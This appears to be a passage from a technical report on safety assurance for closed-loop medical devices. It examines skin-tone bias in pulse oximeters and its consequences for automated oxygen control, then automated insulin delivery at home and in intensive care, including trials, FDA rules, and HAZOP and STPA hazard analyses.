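Textbooks commonly approximate saturation as 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.5 gives 97.5% and an R of 1 gives 85%. Real devices use a curve that manufacturers obtain by experiment, because simple theory predicts poorly how light scatters through tissue. *Impacts of Skin Color and Hypoxemia on Noninvasive Assessment* (Aoki, Barrant and colleagues, 2023) explains that manufacturers calibrate most reliable oximeters by lowering the oxygen levels of healthy volunteers, and usually extrapolate the curve below the levels that volunteers can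 reach. The curve is therefore least certain for the sickest patients.

Melanin, the main pigment in skin, would cancel out of the calculation exactly if the oximeter's red light had a single wavelength. If melanin blocked half of that light, it would halve both the pulsing and the steady part, and R would stay the same. But most oximeters use light-emitting diodes, which produce a narrow band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. The red light that passes through dark skin therefore has a slightly longer wavelength on average. Oxygen-poor haemoglobin absorbs less of that light, so R falls and the reading rises.

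Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, attribute the bias to this combination of melanin and broad-band light, and propose single-wavelength light sources as the remedy. Their evidence is a model based on published error figures, so the explanation and the remedy still need a clinical test. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* gives more direct evidence of pigment's role from an experiment on live pigs, in which pigment weakened the red signal's response to changes in oxygen. An oximeter with this weaker response would show too small a drop when a patient's oxygen falls, which fits the many clinical reports that the overestimate grows at low saturations.

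### Hidden low oxygen in hospital records

Researchers knew about the problem long before it received much attention. Bickler and colleagues reported in 2005 that some oximeters read too high in healthy volunteers with dark skin, according to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's devices. For the next 15 years, the problem was what ISO 21448, the car standard, calls a known hazardous scenario.

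In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues counted how often hospital patients' true oxygen saturation was below 88% when the oximeter showed a reassuring 92% to 96%. They compared oximeter readings with arterial blood results recorded no more than 10 minutes apart in two groups of patients. The first group was adults receiving extra oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital in early 2020 (1,333 White and 276 Black patients). The second was patients in intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015 (7,342 White and 1,050 Black patients).

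| Hospitals | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| 178 intensive care units | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

Hidden low oxygen was about three times as common in Black patients as in White patients, and adjusting for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation barely changed the Michigan figures. Some White patients also had hidden low oxygen, and most readings in this range were safe for both groups.

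Other studies of patient records also found hidden low oxygen more often in Black patients than in White patients. *Skin pigment affects oxygen monitor* (VUMC News, 2022) reports a study of 1,024 patients on ventilators at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which also found a threefold difference at readings of 92% to 96%. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, a study of 1,061 patients, found a smaller gap, with hidden low oxygen in 9.6% of readings in Black children and 5.8% in White children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study on the general wards of American veterans' hospitals, found that a recent blood test that matched the oximeter was a less reliable sign that later readings would be accurate for Black patients than for White patients. This undermines the precaution of checking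 the oximeter once against a blood test and trusting it afterwards.

Hospital records are weak evidence for several reasons. Saturation in a very ill patient can change a lot in 10 minutes. Doctors tend to take arterial blood from patients they are already worried about, so the rates probably overstate the problem among patients in general. According to the Masimo study, Sjoding and colleagues pooled oximeters from several manufacturers, which makes it impossible to tell whether all the devices had the fault or only some.

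### Recorded race and measured skin colour

The biggest weakness of these studies is that they compared races, although the proposed cause is pigment. Skin colour varies widely within each of the groups recorded as Black, Asian or Hispanic. A difference between races could also come from illnesses or circulation problems that are more common in one group. A study that uses race as a substitute for skin colour may therefore underestimate the effect of pigment or blame pigment for an effect that has another cause.

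Researchers can measure skin colour with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records the light the skin reflects. From the lightness of the skin (L*) and its yellowness (b*), they calculate the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*), in degrees

A high angle means light skin, and a negative angle means brown or dark skin. Someone with L* = 65 and b* = 15 has an ITA of 45°, which counts as light, while L* = 35 with the same b* gives −45°, which counts as dark.

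Two large prospective studies have used this measurement. The first was EquiOx, which the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) summarises from a conference presentation. Researchers in San Francisco took 1,760 simultaneous pairs of readings from 631 intensive care patients. The oximeters mostly read too low, by a median of 1.7 percentage points. Readings were 0.5 points higher in dark skin than in light skin after adjustment, so the typical error was smaller in patients with dark skin. But a fifth of all readings were too high, which is the dangerous kind of error. These readings were more likely in patients who were Black or had dark skin, and in those with low oxygen, a low body temperature or poor blood flow to the finger.

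*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence. It tested five cheap fingertip oximeters that England's health service had given to people with covid-19 to use at home. The 903 participants were on ventilators in 24 intensive care units, and were chosen because they already had a tube in an artery from which staff could take blood. Staff put the oximeters on the patient's fingers immediately before taking each blood sample, which produced 11,018 pairs of oximeter and blood readings. At a given true saturation, all five oximeters read higher on dark skin, by an average of 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points.

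These small differences had large effects near the cut-off for seeking help. The health service had told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters still showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for dark skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin, depending on the model. The rates for dark skin were 2.3 to 7.1 times as high. The choice of model mattered at least as much as skin colour, since the worst oximeter missed low oxygen more often in light skin than the best one did in dark skin.

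False alarms, by contrast, were more common in light skin, so part of the problem is that one cut-off gives a different balance of missed cases and false alarms in each group. But the oximeters also tended to be worse at distinguishing low from adequate oxygen in dark skin at any cut-off, so using a different cut-off for dark skin would not fully solve the problem.

The five home oximeters may not represent the more expensive ones that hospitals use, and poor circulation in very ill patients may have exaggerated the effect. Some studies of hospital devices found little or no bias. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* combined nine studies of a single device, with over 10,000 data points, and found that the largest significant difference between dark and light skin was 0.28 points. In *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*,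 a hospital study that rated skin colour on a visual scale, one device's errors stayed within its expected range and did not increase steadily with darker skin. Early results from a prospective trial by Masimo, which measured skin colour, showed similar accuracy across skin colours, according to Medical Economics (2025). However, the full results were not yet out, and the company has an interest in the outcome.

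However, counting the studies for and against would be misleading. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, a systematic review from 2024, found that 9 of 18 prospective clinical studies reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone. The largest of the nine had 400 participants but only one in the group with dark skin, so it could not have found the bias. Taken together, the evidence most plausibly means that the bias is real in many oximeters, small in some, and worst when the patient's oxygen is low.

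### How a biased oximeter passes its accuracy test

Regulators and standards bodies judge oximeters by the accuracy root mean square, or ARMS. Testers subtract the true saturation from each reading, square the differences, average them, and take the square root:

ARMS = √(sum of (reading − true saturation)² / n)

Squaring prevents errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. ARMS combines the bias, which is the average error, with the spread of individual errors around that average (ARMS² = bias² + spread²). It does not show whether a high value comes from bias or spread, or which people's readings were wrong.

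Suppose a manufacturer tests an oximeter on ten people, eight with light skin and two with dark skin, and takes 20 readings from each person. The oximeter passes if its ARMS is below 3 percentage points.

| Group | Share of readings | Bias | Spread | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 80% | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Dark skin | 20% | +4 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Everyone | 100% | +0.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

The overall figure is √(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20) = √7.2, or about 2.7, so the oximeter passes. On the two people with dark skin alone, it would have failed badly. If a patient's true saturation is 88% and the errors follow a bell curve, the device shows 92% or more about 2% of the time in light skin and 50% in dark skin. With a spread of 2 in both groups, the bias in the smaller group could reach nearly 5 points before the device failed. If that group supplied only a tenth of the readings, its bias could reach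 7 points.

The test manufacturers have had to pass was not much stricter than this. Martin and colleagues point out that the current international standard for oximeters, from ISO, requires readings from only 10 people, has no skin tone requirement and relies on ARMS alone. In their own data, ARMS showed no consistent pattern across skin tones, because the spread of the errors was much larger than the differences in bias. Since 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had recommended including people with dark skin, but only as 15% of a small sample. The recommendation had a limited effect. The trade magazine RT described an analysis in which only 25% of the clearance summaries published since then mentioned testing on diverse skin tones.

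An oximeter's sensitivity to melanin is a performance insufficiency, because its light source and calibration curve cannot give the same accuracy on all skin tones. The accuracy requirement is an insufficiency of specification, and probably the more serious one, because an engineer could have met the requirement and still produced a dangerous device, with little reason to look for the problem. Patients with dark skin were within the operating domain, since doctors used oximeters on everyone.

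### When a machine adjusts the oxygen

A nurse who sees a reading of 94% can still notice that a patient is breathless or confused and ask for a blood test. An automated oxygen controller, a form of closed-loop control, relies only on the reading. It raises the oxygen supply when the reading is below a target and lowers it when the reading is above. Some ventilators for preterm infants already work this way.

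Suppose the target is 94% and the oximeter reads 3 points too high on a patient. When the patient's true saturation is 94%, the display shows 97%, so the controller reduces the oxygen until the display shows 94%. The true saturation is then 91%. In general, a controller that works properly holds the patient at the target minus the bias. Averaging many readings reduces random errors but not the bias, so better control software would only keep the patient more steadily at the wrong level.

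The usual safeguards can also fail when the oximeter reads too high. If it reads three points high, a low-oxygen alarm set at 88% will sound only when the true saturation has fallen to 85%, because the alarm uses the same sensor. Staff may also see the system reducing the oxygen supply and think the patient is recovering. A second oximeter of the same model would probably share the bias, so an independent check has to use another method, such as regular arterial blood tests. Automated insulin systems similarly depend on a glucose sensor.

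How much harm this causes is uncertain, because the evidence for reading errors is stronger than the evidence for their effects on treatment and health. Comparisons with arterial blood have shown that some oximeters read higher on dark skin and so miss more cases of low oxygen, but not whether the readings misled doctors or changed anyone's treatment. Other studies have found that patients whose low oxygen was missed do worse. One study of 26,603 intensive care patients, listed in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, linked missed low oxygen with higher mortality. But the sickest patients often have poor circulation, which makes oximeters less accurate, so severe illness could explain both the missed cases and the deaths. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a 2024 systematic review, found the evidence on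 unequal clinical harm insufficient for firm conclusions, though it pointed towards poorer treatment for Black patients whose low oxygen went undetected.

The claim that an automated controller would cause harm is a further inference, based on the sensor's known errors and how feedback works. The inference is strong for an oximeter that reads too high, but the direction of the error depends on the device. The oximeters in EquiOx mostly read too low, so a controller using them would usually have given patients somewhat more oxygen than intended, with a smaller excess on average in those with dark skin. Researchers would have to take arterial samples from patients of different skin colours while a particular controller was running to settle the question for that controller.

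### What the FDA's draft would and would not detect

The FDA warned doctors and patients about the limits of oximeters in February 2021 and consulted expert panels in 2022 and 2024. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance issued that January, proposes a much more demanding test:

- At least 150 healthy adults, with 3,000 or more pairs of readings spread over true saturations from 70% to 100%.
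- A visual rating of each person's forehead on the Monk scale, which has ten skin tones, and an ITA measurement on the forehead and where the sensor sits. At least a quarter of participants must come from each of three bands of the Monk scale, and at least half of those in the darkest band must have an ITA of −50° or lower.
- An overall ARMS below 3%.
- A difference in bias between any two of the bands below 3.5 points when the true saturation is 70% to 85%, and below 1.5 points when it is higher. The same limits apply to the difference in bias over 100 degrees of ITA.

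The manufacturer must meet each limit with statistical confidence, which is harder than having an average below it. The oximeter in the worked example would fail, because the difference in bias between its two groups is 4 points. Enlarging the sample without adding the limits on bias would have achieved much less, because with a quarter of the readings from people with dark skin, the same oximeter would have an overall ARMS of 2.8%, still below 3%.

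Martin and colleagues think the 1.5-point limit is too lenient, since it is at the upper end of the differences they found in their five oximeters. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose two patients have a true saturation of 91%, and an oximeter with a spread of 2 points is unbiased for the first but reads 1 point too high on average for the second. The chance of a reading above 94% is about 7% for the first patient and 16% for the second. An oximeter with that difference between skin tones could well pass the FDA's test, yet it would miss low oxygen more than twice as often in one group.

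The draft also relies on healthy volunteers, although the patients who need an oximeter most are ill. In EquiOx, the ARMS was 3.9%, well above the draft's limit. Poor blood flow to the fingers seems to make the skin-tone bias worse, but the draft allows manufacturers to check accuracy under low blood flow with an electronic simulator. According to the draft itself, such simulators may not reproduce everything that affects an oximeter and are unsuitable for evaluating the accuracy of its saturation readings. The draft's most serious gap seems to be that no part of the proposed test requires dark skin, low oxygen and poor circulation together, though all three can easily occur in the same patient.

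The limits on bias also apply to group averages. Two people in the darkest band could have errors of +4 and −4 points, which average to zero. An automated controller treats one patient at a time, and would keep the first person's true oxygen saturation 4 points below the target for as long as the error lasted. Testing under the draft would also miss a bias in any group that the testers did not separate out, such as people with diabetes. EquiOx also found an association between diabetes and readings that were too high.

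According to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*, the guidance would not cover oximeters sold for general wellness, sport or aviation, which the FDA does not review. It would also not bind manufacturers of the devices it does cover, because they may propose another way of meeting the law. The FDA has not yet finalised it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October 2026 that finalising it was among the agency's second-tier priorities for the coming year, which the FDA will publish if resources permit.

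## Automated insulin delivery at home and in intensive care

Many people with diabetes already rely on closed-loop control, in which an automated system measures glucose and adjusts insulin delivery every few minutes. In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the tissues. Too little insulin raises glucose, which damages the body over years, and can much sooner cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids. Too much insulin can lower glucose enough to cause confusion, loss of consciousness or death.

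Intensive care units also have to control patients' glucose, because severe illness disturbs it and many of their patients have diabetes. Researchers have tested automated insulin delivery at home in randomised trials. A project in England on an autonomous pump for intensive care had to search for hazards before there was any record of use.

### How the loop works

A home system consists of a sensor, a controller and a pump. The sensor sits under the skin and measures glucose in the fluid between the cells, where changes in glucose lag several minutes behind those in the blood. The controller is software that predicts glucose levels and calculates a dose of insulin. The pump delivers the insulin through a thin tube into the fat under the skin. Control-IQ, a controller from Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, according to *Real-World Patient-Reported Outcomes and Glycemic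 Results with Initiation of Control-IQ Technology*.

Most controllers use one of three kinds of algorithm, as *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* explains. A proportional-integral-derivative controller reacts to how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the body to predict the effects of possible doses and picks those with the best predicted result. Fuzzy logic puts numbers on rules of thumb, such as giving much more insulin when glucose is high and rising fast.

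All three have to account for the delay in insulin's action. Insulin under the skin typically takes an hour or more to reach its full effect and keeps working for several hours. A controller can stop delivering insulin but can't remove what the pump has delivered, so it has to act on a forecast. That forecast can be wrong when something happens that the sensor has not yet registered. Food raises glucose faster than a dose given after the rise can lower it, so most home systems are "hybrid", meaning that the user enters each meal in advance and the controller handles the rest.

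### Three hazards without a fault

Suppose one unit of insulin covers 10 grams of carbohydrate for a user, or lowers their glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The user's glucose is 130 mg/dL, within the usual target range of 70 to 180. The user declares a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, gets 6 units, and then eats only 40 grams. The 2 extra units would eventually lower glucose by 100 mg/dL, to 30, which is dangerously low.

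The controller predicts the fall and stops the background insulin, which normally runs at 0.8 units an hour. Stopping it for two hours withholds 1.6 units, which would have lowered glucose by 80 mg/dL, but only gradually over the following hours. If a third of that drop has been avoided by the time the extra mealtime insulin has acted in full, glucose still falls to about 57 mg/dL. The user then needs sugar quickly, even though the sensor, software and pump have all worked correctly.

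Exercise causes a similar problem because it makes the body more sensitive to insulin already in it. Omnipod 5, another home system, has an activity setting that reduces insulin delivery and raises the glucose target to 150 mg/dL, according to a regulatory summary republished by the consultancy Innolitics. But the user has to select it, and a child who suddenly joins a football game may not. This is best seen as an insufficiency of specification, because the design depends on users for information they predictably forget to give.

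The sensor's error under pressure is a performance insufficiency. A sleeper who rolls onto the sensor can disturb the fluid around it, so the reading falls although the blood glucose has not changed. If the controller then withholds insulin for two hours, the user in the example could be up to 80 mg/dL higher by morning. A false low-glucose alarm may also lead someone to eat sugar they don't need. When the sleeper rolls off the sensor, the reading climbs quickly, and a controller that treats the climb as real could give extra insulin.

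After 20 minutes without sensor data, Omnipod 5 gives no more than the preprogrammed background insulin. This protection would not help the sleeper, because the sensor keeps sending readings that are plausible but wrong.

### What the trials found

In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (2019), Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues tested Control-IQ, a closed-loop system, at seven American university centres. They randomly assigned 112 people to use it and 56 to a control group, who had a sensor and a pump but adjusted the insulin themselves. Participants were 14 to 71 years old, and all 168 completed the trial.

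| Outcome over six months | Closed loop | Control | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at 70 to 180 mg/dL | 71% | 59% | +11 points (2.6 hours a day) |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 27% | 38% | −10 points (2.4 hours a day) |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.58% | 2.25% | −0.88 points (13 minutes a day) |
| Time below 54 mg/dL | 0.29% | 0.35% | −0.10 points (about 1.4 minutes a day) |
| Glycated haemoglobin | 7.06% | 7.39% | −0.33 points |

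The system reduced both high and low glucose, which is hard to do by simply giving more or less insulin. The benefit was greatest just before dawn, when users are usually asleep.

In the first four rows, the sensor that guided the controller also measured the result. If the sensor read too high, the controller would keep the user's glucose too low while the record showed it on target. A biased oximeter creates the same problem for an oxygen controller. Glycated haemoglobin is a useful check because laboratories measure it in the blood without the sensor. It reflects average glucose over roughly three months, so its fall confirms that the average improved. But it can't confirm the reduction in brief lows, and the typical participant in the closed-loop group checked the sensor with a finger-prick test only about once every five days.

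Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, which the trial defined as low glucose that left a person needing help because of altered consciousness. This is reassuring, but the closed-loop group contributed only about 56 patient-years, so by the rule for runs without failures, the 95% upper bound is 3 divided by 56, or about 5 episodes per 100 patient-years. In the year before the trial, 7 of the 168 participants had at least one severe episode. At that rate, we would expect two or three people in the closed-loop group to have one during the six months, with about a 10% chance that nobody would. The control group also had none, so the trial can't show whether the system prevents severe episodes. Brown and colleagues cite a 12-week trial of a different algorithm in which the closed-loop group had five severe episodes.

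Faults caused most of the adverse events recorded in the trial. One person in the closed-loop group developed ketoacidosis after the tubing that carries insulin into the body failed, and similar failures caused almost all of the 13 milder episodes of high glucose in that group. In March 2019, the researchers also found a software error that could stop insulin delivery for several hours or give an unwanted dose when delivery restarted. The error caused no serious harm, but they suspended automatic control for 33 people, for a median of 14 days, until an update was ready.

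A functional insufficiency is much less likely to appear in a list of adverse events. The closed-loop group spent about 23 minutes a day below 70 mg/dL, and the published results do not separate the lows that followed exercise from those that followed a wrongly declared meal. Finding the triggering conditions would require the cause of each low as well as the total time spent low.

The participants were also a fairly select group. Before the trial, 79% used an insulin pump and 70% used a continuous sensor, far more than among Americans with type 1 diabetes in general. In the closed-loop group, 40% had an advanced degree and 94% had private health insurance. Brown and colleagues found consistent benefits across income and education levels, but few participants had low incomes. A system that relies on users to declare meals correctly could do worse among people with less training or less time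 to count carbohydrates.

*Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* (2024) followed users for 12 months and reported lower rates of severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis than in historical data. Historical rates of severe hypoglycaemia are high, at 35 to 40 episodes per 100 patient-years in long-term follow-up of one earlier trial. A comparison with historical data is weaker evidence than a randomised one, because sensors and insulins have improved and people who choose an automated system may differ from those who don't. Even so, a difference of that size in severe hypoglycaemia would be hard to explain if the controller often caused it.

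Another way to deal with wrongly declared meals is to stop asking users to declare them. Daly, Boughton and colleagues (2023), in *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes*, tested a system without mealtime doses in 26 adults, who used it for eight weeks and their standard insulin treatment for another eight. This removes one source of error, but the controller can detect a meal only after glucose has started to rise. Many people with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin, which makes this delay easier to tolerate than in type 1.

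### Testing on simulated patients

Developers can test a controller on a computer before giving it to anyone. The best-known tool is a simulator built by the universities of Virginia and Padova, which models how meals and insulin change glucose in type 1 diabetes. Its standard population has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. In 2008, the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal studies of closed-loop controllers, but developers still have to test the controllers in people.

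The simulator lets engineers rerun the same events with different software, as investigators did after the Tempe crash. An engineer can give a virtual child twice the correct mealtime insulin dose, record how low the glucose goes, change the controller and try again, which would be unethical with a real child. Simulation works unusually well for glucose because researchers have thoroughly studied its response to food and insulin. Few other treatments have a comparable model.

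The simulator produces only the disturbances that someone has programmed into it. Its standard version covers meals, insulin and ordinary sensor error, but not exercise, fever, a blocked insulin tube or a user who misreports a meal. Researchers have added some of these, and an engineer who knows that pressure on a sensor can cause a false low reading can add one to a simulated night. The simulator is therefore good for testing known hazardous scenarios but of little use for finding unknown ones.

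Testing on many virtual patients can also give false confidence. If a system keeps all 300 safe, that is evidence that its failure rate is at most about 1%, but only for patients and days like those simulated.

### What the FDA requires

The FDA authorised Control-IQ in December 2019 and created a new category for it, the interoperable automated glycemic controller. In the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), the agency lists 12 risks of such devices and the "special controls", or category-specific rules, that manufacturers must follow to reduce them. The main ones are:

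- Clinical data that represent the intended users and clinically relevant situations, and a study showing that intended users can operate the device safely.
- Performance specifications for the sensors and pumps that connect to the controller. The controller may normally take readings only from sensors that the FDA has cleared in a separate category, which it set up in the FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022).
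- Evidence that treatment stays safe when the devices lose contact with each other.
- A stored record of commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections.
- Training that may cover situations in which people should not use the device, and labelling that reports how often severe hypoglycaemia and ketoacidosis occurred in the clinical study.
- Data collection after release to look for rare adverse events, if the FDA considers it necessary.

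Some of these rules address functional insufficiencies without using the term. One of the 12 risks is that connected devices perform too poorly for the controller to be safe, which includes a sensor that is working but is not accurate enough. The required clinical data can also reveal that a design is dangerous, whatever the cause.

The rules are weaker on unknown hazards. Manufacturers must show that they have adequately controlled "all hazards", but the FDA does not say how to find them. It also sets no maximum rate of severe hypoglycaemia, requiring only that clinical performance be "appropriate, as determined by FDA". The event record would help investigators after an accident, but it need not include what the user ate or whether they exercised. MobiHealthNews, a trade publication, quoted the FDA's warning that incorrect calculations and delayed insulin could still occur even though the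 agency had assessed the system's reliability.

The category has since become an established route to market. A new controller must be substantially equivalent to one already sold. The FDA (2025) cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm by this route in December. The following February, the FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) cleared Medtronic software that responds to predicted low glucose.

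In 2023, the FDA also published general, non-binding guidance on closed-loop devices. It covers issues that apply well beyond diabetes, such as how to justify a computer model of the patient, what the device should do when it leaves automatic control, and how users might lose track of what it is doing.

### The same task in intensive care

The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes a project on infusion pumps that would adjust drug doses on their own in intensive care. The researchers looked for hazards in the whole clinical system, including the staff, not just the pump.

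As part of the project, Sujan, White and colleagues (2022), in *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, interviewed 26 people about one imagined patient. He is 68, has type 2 diabetes, and needs insulin through a vein while he recovers from pneumonia and sepsis. The interviews covered three ways of treating him:

- By hand. A nurse checks about 70 pieces of information before starting the infusion, then reviews his blood glucose and changes the rate according to a written protocol.
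- With an automated pump, which checks barcodes, programmes itself and starts. It asks the nurse to step in only if the available records suggest that the usual protocol may not work.
- With an autonomous pump, which chooses the protocol, measures glucose continuously through a central vein, and adapts the insulin rate to him within preset limits.

The interviewees were 4 former patients, 13 hospital staff, 5 technology developers and 4 regulators. None of them had used the autonomous pump, so their answers are evidence about possible hazards but not about how often those hazards would occur.

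| | At home | In intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Sensor under the skin | Continuous sampling from a central vein |
| Insulin | Under the skin, slow to act | Into a vein, quicker to act and to wear off |
| Common disturbances | Meals, exercise, pressure on the sensor | Infection, other drugs, starting and stopping feed |
| Who could supply missing information | Mostly the user | Several doctors, nurses and pharmacists |
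| Who takes over | The user | The bedside nurse |
| Evidence | Randomised trials and routine use | Interviews and hazard analysis |

The hospital pump has some advantages, since its measurements don't depend on a sensor that the patient can lie on, and faster insulin makes errors easier to correct. But it has much more to take into account. One member of the hospital's teaching staff listed disturbances that a pump guided mainly by glucose readings could miss. Patients with sepsis may be on steroids or adrenaline, both of which affect glucose. Staff may start a feed, then stop it if the patient vomits. Some other drugs come dissolved in 5% dextrose, a sugar solution, and others in salt water.

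The dextrose could add up to a significant amount, because patients in this unit can have 6 to 12 infusions at once. If several of them together deliver 60 millilitres of 5% dextrose an hour, the patient gets 3 grams of sugar an hour, or 72 grams a day. If a pharmacist then mixes those drugs in saline instead, the patient stops getting that sugar while the insulin continues at the old rate. This could happen without the pharmacist making a mistake or any pump failing.

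A nurse described another missing input, saying that she could sometimes tell what patients needed, or that they were about to get worse, just by looking at them. The software that could recommend more fluid for a visibly waterlogged patient also lacked this kind of information. Her claim is hard to test, and clinicians' impressions can be wrong, but a pump that had only glucose readings and electronic records could not use them.

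One of the regulators mentioned artificial data as a way of covering rare situations, but such data have the same limit as simulated patients.

### Handing control back to a nurse

At home, the person who takes over from the autonomous pump usually knows what they have just eaten. The hospital staff foresaw several reasons why an intensive care nurse might take over too late or with too little information.

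The first is deciding when the pump should sound an alarm. The teacher who listed the disturbances imagined a patient whose glucose stays at 25 millimoles per litre (450 mg/dL) although the pump is already giving 4 millilitres of insulin an hour, the top of its planned range. If glucose has not fallen after 15 minutes, should the pump go up to 6, 8 or 12? A higher rate might be right for a patient on steroids, but it might also add too much insulin before the earlier doses have taken full effect. A fixed limit protects against an overdose, but somebody has to choose it, and a pump that stays at its limit without sounding an alarm could leave a serious problem untreated.

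Staff wanted alerts and feedback to keep them informed, but an important alarm from the pump could easily be missed among the others. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate that a professional in intensive care can face over 1,000 alarms per shift, which is more than one a minute over 12 hours.

Automation could also remove a routine that keeps nurses informed. The same nurse said she checks the pumps while examining the patient, so an autonomous pump would save her only seconds. But the manual work gives her a regular reason to look at the pump and the patient together, and without it she may know less about the patient when she has to intervene. Other staff worried that colleagues would lose the skill of adjusting insulin or trust the pump too readily. One developer compared the nurse's new role to monitoring a nuclear power plant from a control room, which requires different training from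 using a pump.

Responsibility was also unclear. A nurse asked whether "the pump didn't tell me" would be good enough if a patient died. Several interviewees expected the pump's records to make investigations easier, but others feared that clinicians would be blamed by default. A nurse who expects to be blamed might check every change the pump makes, which would cancel much of the benefit.

The York team recommended that developers design for handovers and analyse hazards across the whole clinical pathway. Preston, Sujan and Habli later reviewed 22 projects from the same programme in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (2025). They concluded that only one, on ambulance calls, had applied a method for understanding the wider work system. That count seems too low, because the insulin project had studied the clinical system with a method designed for that purpose.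 Even if the true count is somewhat higher, most developers in a programme devoted to safety were still concentrating on the technology.

### HAZOP

A traditional failure analysis of the autonomous pump would examine its motor, sampling line, battery and code. It could easily leave out a stopped feed, because the feed belongs to a different device and a nurse who stops it for a vomiting patient has not caused a failure. Three other methods do not start from broken parts.

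A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, comes from the chemical industry. A team takes each intended flow or action and combines it with a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "late". For each combination, the team asks what could cause that deviation and what would follow. The method would work like this for the insulin rate in the York scenario:

| Guide word | Deviation | A possible cause without a fault |
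|---|---|---|
| No | The patient gets no insulin despite high glucose | Staff pause the pump for a scan and get called away |
| More | The patient gets more than he needs | A nurse stops the feed |
| Less | The patient gets less than he needs | Steroids raise his requirement above the preset limit |
| Late | The rate rises only after glucose is already high | Staff start a feed without entering it |
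| As well as | The patient gets sugar along with the insulin | Another drug comes in 5% dextrose |
| Other than | The pump follows an unsuitable protocol | A new prescription is not yet in the electronic record |

This method improves on failure analysis because the team starts with the deviation and can accept any cause for it. However, the team has to think of the causes itself, since the guide words don't supply them. A team of software engineers could spend an hour on "more insulin" without thinking of the feed, while an intensive-care nurse would probably mention it immediately.

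### STPA, with one row worked in full

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as a problem of control. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) describe its four steps in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. Next, they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would be dangerous to give, to omit, or to give at the wrong time. Finally, they work out why each one might happen.

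Hagiwara and colleagues applied the method to doctors using diagnostic software. One row of an analysis of the insulin pump, laid out vertically, could look like this:

| Part of the row | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | The patient suffers brain injury or dies |
| Hazard | His glucose falls below 70 mg/dL while insulin is running |
| Controller and action | The autonomous pump delivers insulin |
| Unsafe control action | The pump keeps delivering insulin at the old rate after a nurse stops the feed (wrong timing: continues too long) |
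| Loss scenario | He vomits and the nurse stops the feed. The feed pump sends no data to the insulin pump. His glucose is still in range, so the insulin continues |
| Safety constraint | The insulin pump must reduce delivery when the feed stops, without waiting for glucose to fall |
| Design requirement | The feed pump reports whether it is running. If the report is missing, the insulin pump uses a lower maximum rate and asks the nurse |
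| Test | Stop a simulated feed at several insulin rates and record the lowest glucose |

A rough calculation shows how much time there would be. Suppose the feed supplies 8 grams of glucose an hour and the insulin exactly balances it. In an 80-kilogram adult, glucose spreads through about 16 litres (160 decilitres) of body fluid. If the feed stops and the insulin doesn't change, glucose falls by 8,000 mg / 160 dL = 50 mg/dL an hour. Starting from 140 mg/dL, it would reach 70 mg/dL in 84 minutes.

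This estimate is pessimistic, since the gut keeps absorbing food for a while and the liver can release glucose. The autonomous pump would also detect the fall in glucose and respond, perhaps sooner than a nurse who tested the blood every hour or two. But a nurse adjusting the insulin by hand could lower it as soon as she stopped the feed. The autonomous pump would need a data link to respond as early, and this row is useful mainly because it leads to that requirement.

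Analysts using STPA can treat the nurse as a controller too. A second row might state that she does not tell the insulin pump that the feed has stopped because she is busy keeping the vomiting patient's airway clear. In a failure analysis, they might record this as user error and recommend training. With STPA, they also consider what she knew and whether she had a chance to act, which makes a design that doesn't depend on her remembering look more sensible.

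### FRAM

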